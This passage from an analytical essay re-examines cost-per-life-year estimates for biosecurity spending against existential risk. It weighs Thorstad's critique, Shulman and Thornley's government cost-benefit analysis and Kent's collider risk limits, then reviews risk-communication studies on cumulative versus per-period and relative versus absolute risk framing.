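The highest estimate of N is 12,500 times the lowest. Two of the ranges combine estimates for different dangers. The survey figures of 0.05% and 2% are for natural and engineered pandemics, and the two casualty figures are for war and terrorism. A programme that worked against both dangers in a pair would remove a share of their combined risk, so the lower figure in each pair understates the programme's total effect.

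### Adding the other dangers

Thorstad objects that a world saved from a pandemic could still end in some other way. He splits the total risk per century, r, into a biological part b and a non-biological part n, and assumes that the two kinds of catastrophe never happen in the same century. He otherwise uses the Simple Model, with v equal to 10¹² life-years, or ten billion people living for a hundred years.

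If the programme cuts biological risk by 1% in every century, total risk falls from r to r − 0.01b. The expected future grows by:

10¹² × 0.01b / (r × (r − 0.01b)) life-years

With b at 2% and r at 20%, this is about five billion life-years, and each one costs $50.

Thorstad then argues that people today are unlikely to lower risk in distant centuries. If the programme works only in this century, the gain is:

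10¹² × 0.01b / r life-years

This comes to one billion life-years at $250 each. The table gives the recalculated cost per life-year for all three methods:

| Method | Biological risk per century (b) | Original estimate | r = 20%, cut in every century | r = 20%, cut this century only | r = 1%, cut this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125–5 | $50–2,000 | $250–10,000 | $25–500 |
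| Past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $36,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |
| Laboratory accidents | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $62,500–3.1 million | $3,100–156,000 |

Some of these numbers differ from those in Thorstad's July 2023 working paper. For the survey method at r = 20%, the paper gives $50–200 and then $250–1,000. It miscopies the survey's lower estimate of 0.05% as 0.5%, which makes the upper costs ten times too low.

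There is another slip at r = 1%. Biological risk can't be 2% if the total is only 1%, so Thorstad caps b at 1%. The cost is then $25, but the paper's table for a one-century cut gives $13, the result without the cap.

Both errors understate the cost of biosecurity, so correcting them strengthens Thorstad's argument. His benchmark, based on the best global health charities, is about $100 per life-year. Of the twelve costs in the last two columns, only the $25 figure is below it.

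### Which centuries does the 1% cut cover?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's cost estimate uses the reduction in this century's risk, which is the quantity Thorstad recommends. The $250 billion buys "1 century's worth" of protection, and N is the number of outbreaks expected in one century, so N × R is the reduction in risk over that century. The paper doesn't support Thorstad's claim that it calculates the value of a 1% cut in biological risk "across all time periods" and so mistakenly uses cumulative risk.

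The optimistic assumption is in L. Millett and Snyder-Beattie credit each saved world with a million years, or 10,000 centuries. At a constant risk of 20% per century, a saved world lasts five centuries on average, including this one. Dividing 10,000 by five gives 2,000, which is exactly how much the cost rises between the original estimate and the column for a one-century cut. At a risk of 1%, a saved world lasts 100 centuries and the cost rises a hundredfold. (The $25 is the exception, because of the cap.)

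The column for a cut in every century leaves out most of the cost, because it assumes that a single payment of $250 billion protects humanity for as long as it exists. Millett and Snyder-Beattie didn't propose such a programme. Suppose instead that the $250 billion has to be spent again every century. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity would pay about five times on average, or $1.25 trillion, and gain five billion life-years. That is $250 per life-year, the same as for one century alone. The match is exact for any values of b and r, because the cost and the life-years gained grow in the same proportion as the programme gets longer.

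In this case, protecting one century costs the same per life-year as protecting all of them, provided the estimate includes the whole cost. A permanent programme would be more cost-effective only if its upkeep were cheap. That may be true of some safeguards, but hospitals and laboratories need constant spending.

In comments on the forum post of Thorstad's paper, Ord said he didn't see how ignoring background risk was very different from the first alleged mistake. He is right at least in this case, because the whole difference between 12.5 cents and $250 comes from one assumption about how long humanity will last after this century.

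### Is a million years a reasonable expectation?

Ord also defends that assumption. He thinks it reasonable to give humanity the expected lifespan of a typical species, which for mammals is one to two million years. The one in 400 chance he gives humanity of lasting as long as the nautilus alone adds 1.25 million years to humanity's expected lifespan, slightly more than the million years on which the figure of 10¹⁶ is based.

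The comparison has the same weakness as the nautilus example, because it is evidence about natural dangers and Millett and Snyder-Beattie are mainly concerned with engineered diseases. An average future of 10,000 centuries requires a constant risk of about 0.01% per century. The survey's figure for engineered pandemics is 2%, which is 200 times higher. If this danger alone continued at that rate, humanity would last about 50 centuries, and the lowest cost would be $25 instead of 12.5 cents. Using both the 2% and the million years therefore assumes that the danger from engineered diseases will fall steeply.

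It might do so. If total risk is 20% in each of five centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards, a saved world can expect about 4,100 centuries. The survey method then gives a cost of between 30 cents and $12, which is much closer to the original estimate than to Thorstad's. Even the doubtful reader imagined by Bentham's Bulldog, who gives a saved world only a 1% chance of reaching safety, would raise the original cost by a factor of 100, to between $12.50 and $500. (This counts only the futures that reach safety, and values each at 10¹⁶ life-years.)

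For the programme to match $100 per life-year with the survey's 2%, a saved world would have to last 12.5 centuries on average, which corresponds to a constant total risk of 8% per century. With the survey's 0.05%, it would have to last 500 centuries. With the casualty method, the requirement is between about 1,800 and 5,000 centuries. For laboratory accidents, it is between about 3,100 and 156,000 centuries, and at the upper end even the original estimate does not meet the $100 threshold. Someone who believes the 2% can therefore favour the programme even if they are quite gloomy about later centuries, but with the lower estimates they would have to expect a very long future.

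Thorstad raises a further objection in a footnote, which Ord found more interesting than the paper's main objections. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate N and L separately and multiply them. But dangerous worlds tend to have short futures, so L tends to be low when N is high, and the average of their product can be much lower than the product of their averages.

Suppose that disease is the only danger, and that its risk is equally likely to be 3.9% or 0.1% in every century. The average risk is 2%. A saved world lasts about 26 centuries in the first case and 1,000 in the second, for an average of 513. Removing all of this century's risk gains exactly one century in either case, but multiplying the two averages gives 10.3 centuries, about ten times too many. Ord said he would have loved to see Thorstad develop this point.

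The third mistake Thorstad alleges also concerns L. Standard population forecasts imply only 20 to 30 billion future births in total, far fewer than a constant population of ten billion would produce.

### Expensive compared with what?

The benchmark affects the conclusion almost as much as later risk does. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, puts the average cost of saving a life at $3,500 to $5,500 for its four recommended programmes. At 50 years per life, that is $70–110 per life-year, so Thorstad's $100 benchmark is still about right. He considers this benchmark generous to biosecurity because it leaves out the long-term benefits of better health in poor countries.

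Governments of rich countries pay far more. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, they typically consider anything under $100,000 for a year of life in full health a reasonable purchase. The survey method's estimates are under that threshold in every column of the table. The casualty method's are too, though only just in the worst case. The estimates based on laboratory accidents are under it in some columns but not in others.

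Millett and Snyder-Beattie had already made an estimate for policymakers who care mostly about the near term, discounting later costs and benefits by 1% or 5% a year. At 1% a year, a constant benefit that lasts forever is worth only about as much as 100 undiscounted years of it, compared with 500 years at Thorstad's 20% risk per century. The survey method then gives a cost of $770–30,000 per life-year, about three times Thorstad's corrected figures. They considered this competitive with health spending in rich countries. With the other two methods, discounting raised the cost above $100,000 per life-year, and they accepted that ordinary healthcare would be a better use of the money.

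Thorstad's correction therefore matters most to a donor choosing between biosecurity and malaria nets, and less to a finance ministry that already pays tens of thousands of dollars for each year of life saved.

### Counting only people alive now

A cost estimate can avoid the dispute about later centuries by leaving out almost everyone who would live in them. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit rules that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Their proposals include prototype vaccines, early detection of new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage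 points.

If such a catastrophe kills 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, a cut of 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans alive today, and that share is worth $517 billion, still more than the package costs.

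Later risk hardly affects this result. If a person can expect to live another 40 years, a background risk of 20% per century shortens that by less than two years. The same background risk shortens the expected future in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate from 10,000 centuries to five.

Shulman and Thornley have to convert between periods once. They combine Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics with his 5% for full-scale nuclear war, and get a 17% risk over a hundred years. At a constant rate, this is 1.85% per decade. The conversion shows that there is enough risk for the package to remove 0.1 percentage points, but the benefit depends only on the size of that reduction.

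That number is the weak part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and finding it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. But if the true figure were below about 0.06 points, the package would fail their test even with benefits to future Americans included.

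If lives in every country are counted, a cut of 0.1 percentage points saves five million people at $80,000 each, or $1,600 per life-year if each has 50 years left. This is a good price for a rich government, but it is about sixteen times GiveWell's $100 per life-year. To match GiveWell's figure without counting future generations, the package would have to remove 1.6 of the 1.85 percentage points of risk in the decade. A donor who prefers such work to malaria nets therefore usually has to count future people, which requires some view of later risk.

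Shulman and Thornley also warn advocates against counting benefits to all future generations and then comparing the total with an ordinary government threshold. They argue that a government that funded everything justified this way would spend more than most of its citizens would accept.

### From lives at stake to a limit on risk

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, uses future lives to set a maximum acceptable risk instead of a price. Kent was responding to fears that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, might create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. Arnon Dar and colleagues had argued from astronomical evidence that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, and it may well have been zero. Kent points out that a risk at that upper limit would mean 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion,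 and doubts that any government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people.

Dar and colleagues also confused the risk in one period with the risk over many. They wrote that their limit made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million decades, and a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per decade gives a cumulative 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

Kent derives an acceptable level of risk from British rules on nuclear waste, which require operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it is below one in a million a year. Kent assumes such an accident would kill about five people. The world's population is roughly a billion times larger, so a consistent limit on the risk of killing everyone would be well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Kent then adds 10¹⁷ future lives, assuming that Earth supports ten billion people at a time for a billion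 years. This makes the loss ten million times greater and lowers the limit to well below 10⁻²² a year.

Although both limits are annual rates, the stricter one assumes a billion years of survival. If the background risk were 20% per century, avoiding the catastrophe would save about five centuries of lives, and the limit would be 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At 1% per century, it would be 10⁻¹⁷. Background risk can't raise the limit above 10⁻¹⁵, because people alive today count in full whatever happens later.

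Some people involved in collider policy used background risk differently, suggesting that an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely to cause extinction than an asteroid is, which Kent puts at about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent rejects this test. Everyone alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, but that wouldn't excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year. The asteroid risk is also too small to shorten humanity's expected future much. At 10⁻⁹ a year, it leaves a 37% chance of surviving the whole billion years, so by Kent's method it would barely loosen the limit of 10⁻²².

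## Do people judge risks differently when the measure changes?

Thorstad calls Bostrom's figure "badly misleading" partly because a cut of 10⁻⁸ sounds small, so readers may assume it would be easy to achieve. Researchers could test this by showing some people the 10⁻⁸ cut in cumulative risk and others the 109,000-fold fall in risk per century, then asking both groups how hard the change would be to achieve. No published experiment on existential risk seems to have done so. The closest evidence comes from studies of car accidents, floods and medical treatment, which mostly measured how dangerous a hazard seemed, how well a treatment seemed to work or whether people would act, rather than how hard people thought a risk would be to reduce.

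### One trip or a lifetime of driving

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, tried to explain why so few motorists wore seat belts although most knew that belts worked. Their answer was that people think about one trip at a time. By their estimate, one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. The average American made about 40,000 car trips in fifty years, which raises the chances to about 1% and 33%. (The calculation is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ again, with trips instead of centuries.)

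In one study, 79 people, mostly students, answered an advertisement in a university newspaper. A randomly chosen group of 41 saw the risk per car trip, and the other 38 saw the risk over 40,000 trips. Four of the 41 (10%) expected the information to change their use of seat belts, while 39% of the other group expected to wear them more. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the first group and 78% in the second.

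The groups read different advice as well as different numbers. The per-trip group read that seat belts were "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that they were important and likely to be worth the effort. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the advice. It also recorded only what people expected to do, and Slovic and colleagues had no assurance that the new attitudes would last through years of safe driving.

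They attributed this to people ignoring very small probabilities even when the stakes are high. They cited an earlier experiment in which people ran an imaginary farm and could insure it against five hazards. Every hazard had the same expected loss, $495, and every policy cost $500. Of the players, 73% insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980, but only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which would have meant losing the farm.

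*The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher, 2006) found a similar effect for floods. In two studies, people given the risk of flooding over a longer period, such as 30 years, perceived more danger than people given the risk for one year. Later insurance experiments with real money suggest that the effect can last. Telling people the cumulative probability of a loss still affected their decisions when they decided repeatedly and saw the results.

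Health research has little to add. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 161 articles on how people respond to a single probability and found only one relevant comparison of time periods. In it, people thought a lifetime risk was much higher than a ten-year risk, but the lifetime number was itself higher, and the reviewers rated the evidence as weak.

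The same caution applies to the seat belt and flood examples. A 33% chance of injury over a lifetime is a bigger risk than a one in 100,000 chance on a single car trip, so a stronger reaction to it isn't necessarily a mistake.

### When a longer period makes a reduction look smaller

In these experiments, a longer period makes the danger look greater. It usually makes the benefit of protection look greater too, but only up to a point. Suppose that a wall halves a town's flood risk from 1% to 0.5% a year:

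| Period | Chance of a flood without the wall | Chance with the wall | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 30 years | 26% | 14% | 12 |
| 140 years | 76% | 50% | 25 |
| 1,000 years | 99.996% | 99.3% | 0.7 |
| 2,000 years | 99.9999998% | 99.996% | 0.004 |

The wall does the same thing in every row. It looks much better over 30 years than over one, but almost useless over 2,000 years, because a flood is then nearly certain with or without it. The seat belt and flood experiments used periods like those near the top of the table. Bostrom's figure, for someone who expects a 20% risk in each of ten million centuries, belongs far below the bottom row.

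So the experiments probably predict how readers would react to a level of risk. Someone who hears that humanity has an 84% chance of catastrophe over ten centuries will probably be more alarmed than someone who hears one in six for this century, though the two are equivalent if the risk per century is constant. That alarm may make safety work seem more valuable, but in the Simple Model, a higher risk in later centuries makes a given absolute cut in this century's risk less valuable.

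The experiments are less useful for predicting how people react to a reduction in risk. A chance of 10⁻⁸ is far smaller than any in the farm game, so a reader who behaves like the players may dismiss Bostrom's benefit as nothing, however many lives it represents, which would make his conclusion less persuasive. Thorstad worries instead that the reader will accept the hundred million lives and think the task is easy. Both reactions are plausible, and the same person could have either, depending on whether they were thinking about the benefit or the effort.

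Thorstad's restatement replaces the tiny number with a fall of nearly 20 percentage points per century. A project would seem more attractive if readers thought it would deliver that fall. But Thorstad presents the fall as a requirement, which makes the project look unrealistic.

Describing a small risk by the average time between events may also change how people judge it. One study in the review by Ancker and colleagues found that people were less inclined to act on a risk when they also read that it meant one case every 3,500 years. A shorter interval made no difference. The risk in Thorstad's restatement, one in 543,000 per century, means one catastrophe every 54 million years on average. Stated that way, the risk might sound even safer, and reducing it from 20% to that level might sound even harder, but this is a guess from a single result about health.

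### Do relative reductions persuade people more?

The evidence on relative and absolute reductions is much stronger. Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011) reviewed the research for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, in *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*. They concluded that a relative reduction may seem larger than an absolute one and is more likely to persuade. It was also more persuasive than the "number needed to treat", the number of patients who must take a treatment for one to benefit. Their search ended in October 2007, and none of the comparisons they found measured behaviour.

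A later review of studies of the general public reached a similar conclusion. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, collected 205 findings from 101 studies. Seventeen compared a relative reduction with the risks before and after treatment, or with the difference between them. In fourteen, the relative reduction made people more inclined to act, and the other three showed no significant effect. The reviewers rated this evidence as strong, though many of the studies in the review measured intentions rather than behavior.

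Doctors also respond differently to the same benefit when the measure changes. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk* describes a survey that asked general practitioners to imagine being a 55-year-old woman who could take a drug to prevent death from heart disease. When the survey described the benefit as a 50% cut in the risk of such a death over ten years, 90 of 132 doctors (68%) said they would take the drug. When it described the benefit as a rise from 98% to 99% in the chance of avoiding such a death, 25 of 136 (18%) said they would. The risk fell from 2% to 1% in both versions. In a second example, with a patient at higher risk, 86% said yes to the first description and 16% to the second.

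Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ is an absolute reduction, the less persuasive kind. Thorstad's restatement of it as a 109,000-fold fall in per-century risk changes both the period and the type of reduction, so a reader who finds it startling could be reacting to either. The absolute version, a fall of just under 20 percentage points per century, changes only the period and is a fairer comparison with Bostrom's figure. Both versions look large when the starting risk is 20% per century, but when it is 0.01%, the required cut is 98% in relative terms and less than a hundredth of a percentage point in absolute terms.

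Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that a difference looks larger when a chart shows only the people affected than when it also shows everyone else. Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives may persuade in a similar way, because it seems enormous on its own but much less so beside the 10¹⁶ lives it is part of. However, the evidence is about charts and may not apply to numbers in a sentence.

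The doctors' survey also shows how much the apparent size of a change depends on whether a writer describes survival or catastrophe. Raising survival from 98% to 99% is a gain of about 1%, but it cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, a fall of 50%. For a world that faces a 20% risk in each of ten million centuries, survival gives the larger figure. The change in Bostrom's calculation then removes only one part in 100 million of the cumulative risk, but it multiplies the chance of survival by about 10 to the power 969,092. A writer could make this change seem huge or negligible by choosing which figure to report.

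### Do relative reductions confuse people?

A format can persuade people without confusing them, and the evidence that format affects understanding is weaker than the evidence that it affects persuasion. *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format of the Summary-of-Findings tables in Cochrane review users*, a trial plan by some of the Cochrane reviewers, summarizes the earlier review as finding that people understood relative and absolute reductions equally well, although the relative ones seemed misleadingly large.

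Other summaries are less favourable to relative figures. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013), a guide for people who design aids for patients, warns that relative figures tend to magnify the apparent risk and reduce understanding. It adds that relative reductions look larger than absolute ones particularly when the starting risk is small. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions about Taking Statins* cites an earlier review in which people judged a treatment's effect more accurately when they saw the percentage risks with and without it.

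*Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions*, a randomised study, found that people were mostly insensitive to the size of a relative reduction, whether or not they knew the starting risk. Together with the results on persuasion, this suggests that a relative reduction may impress people largely regardless of its size. Someone who reacts the same way to a 109,000-fold fall and a 54-fold fall will miss how much Thorstad's restatement depends on a 20% starting risk.

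*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) examined 53 findings on whether people could identify, recall, compare or calculate differences in risk. Most of the evidence was weak or insufficient, and none of it compared time periods. But there was strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from rates such as 20 in 100 than from percentages or "1 in X" figures. Bostrom's "one millionth of one percentage point" and a risk of one in 543,000 are both in the harder formats.

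The format can also affect how people react to a risk. In 16 of the 22 findings reviewed by Ancker and colleagues, a risk seemed larger or more worrying when it was written as "1 in X". Ord's "one in six" may therefore alarm people more than "17%" would, even though the period and the size of the risk are the same.

### What a stronger reaction can't show

Both groups in the seat belt experiment had equally good information about whether a belt was worth wearing. Suppose that a belt halves the chance of dying in an accident, takes five seconds to fasten, and saves forty years of life when it prevents a death. Wearing it on one trip takes five seconds and adds about three minutes of expected life. Wearing it on 40,000 trips takes about 56 hours and adds about 83 days. The return is 36 to one in both cases, because the effort and the benefit both grow in proportion to the number of trips. The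 cost and benefit of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's health programme also grew together when humanity paid for it again every century.

On these assumptions, the lifetime figures pushed people towards the better choice. The calculation is what makes it the better choice, regardless of which figures people find more convincing. Slovic and colleagues thought that drivers and safety officials could each believe "with some justice" that their own analysis was correct. Akl and colleagues were similarly unsure whether relative reductions help people make choices that fit their own values.

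Existential risk has no equally simple calculation, because the value of making one century safer depends on q, the chance of surviving all the later ones. An experiment could show whether most readers find Bostrom's or Thorstad's version more persuasive without providing evidence about q.

The experiments give writers a reason to report both measures in the same format. For the change that Thorstad describes, in a world with a constant 20% risk per century, a report could say that out of 100 million such worlds, about 184 would end this century instead of 20 million, and one would last the full billion years instead of none. A reader given only the billion-year figure could think the change was trivial. With only the figure for this century, a reader could think that every project with a cumulative gain of 10⁻⁸ must reduce risk as drastically.
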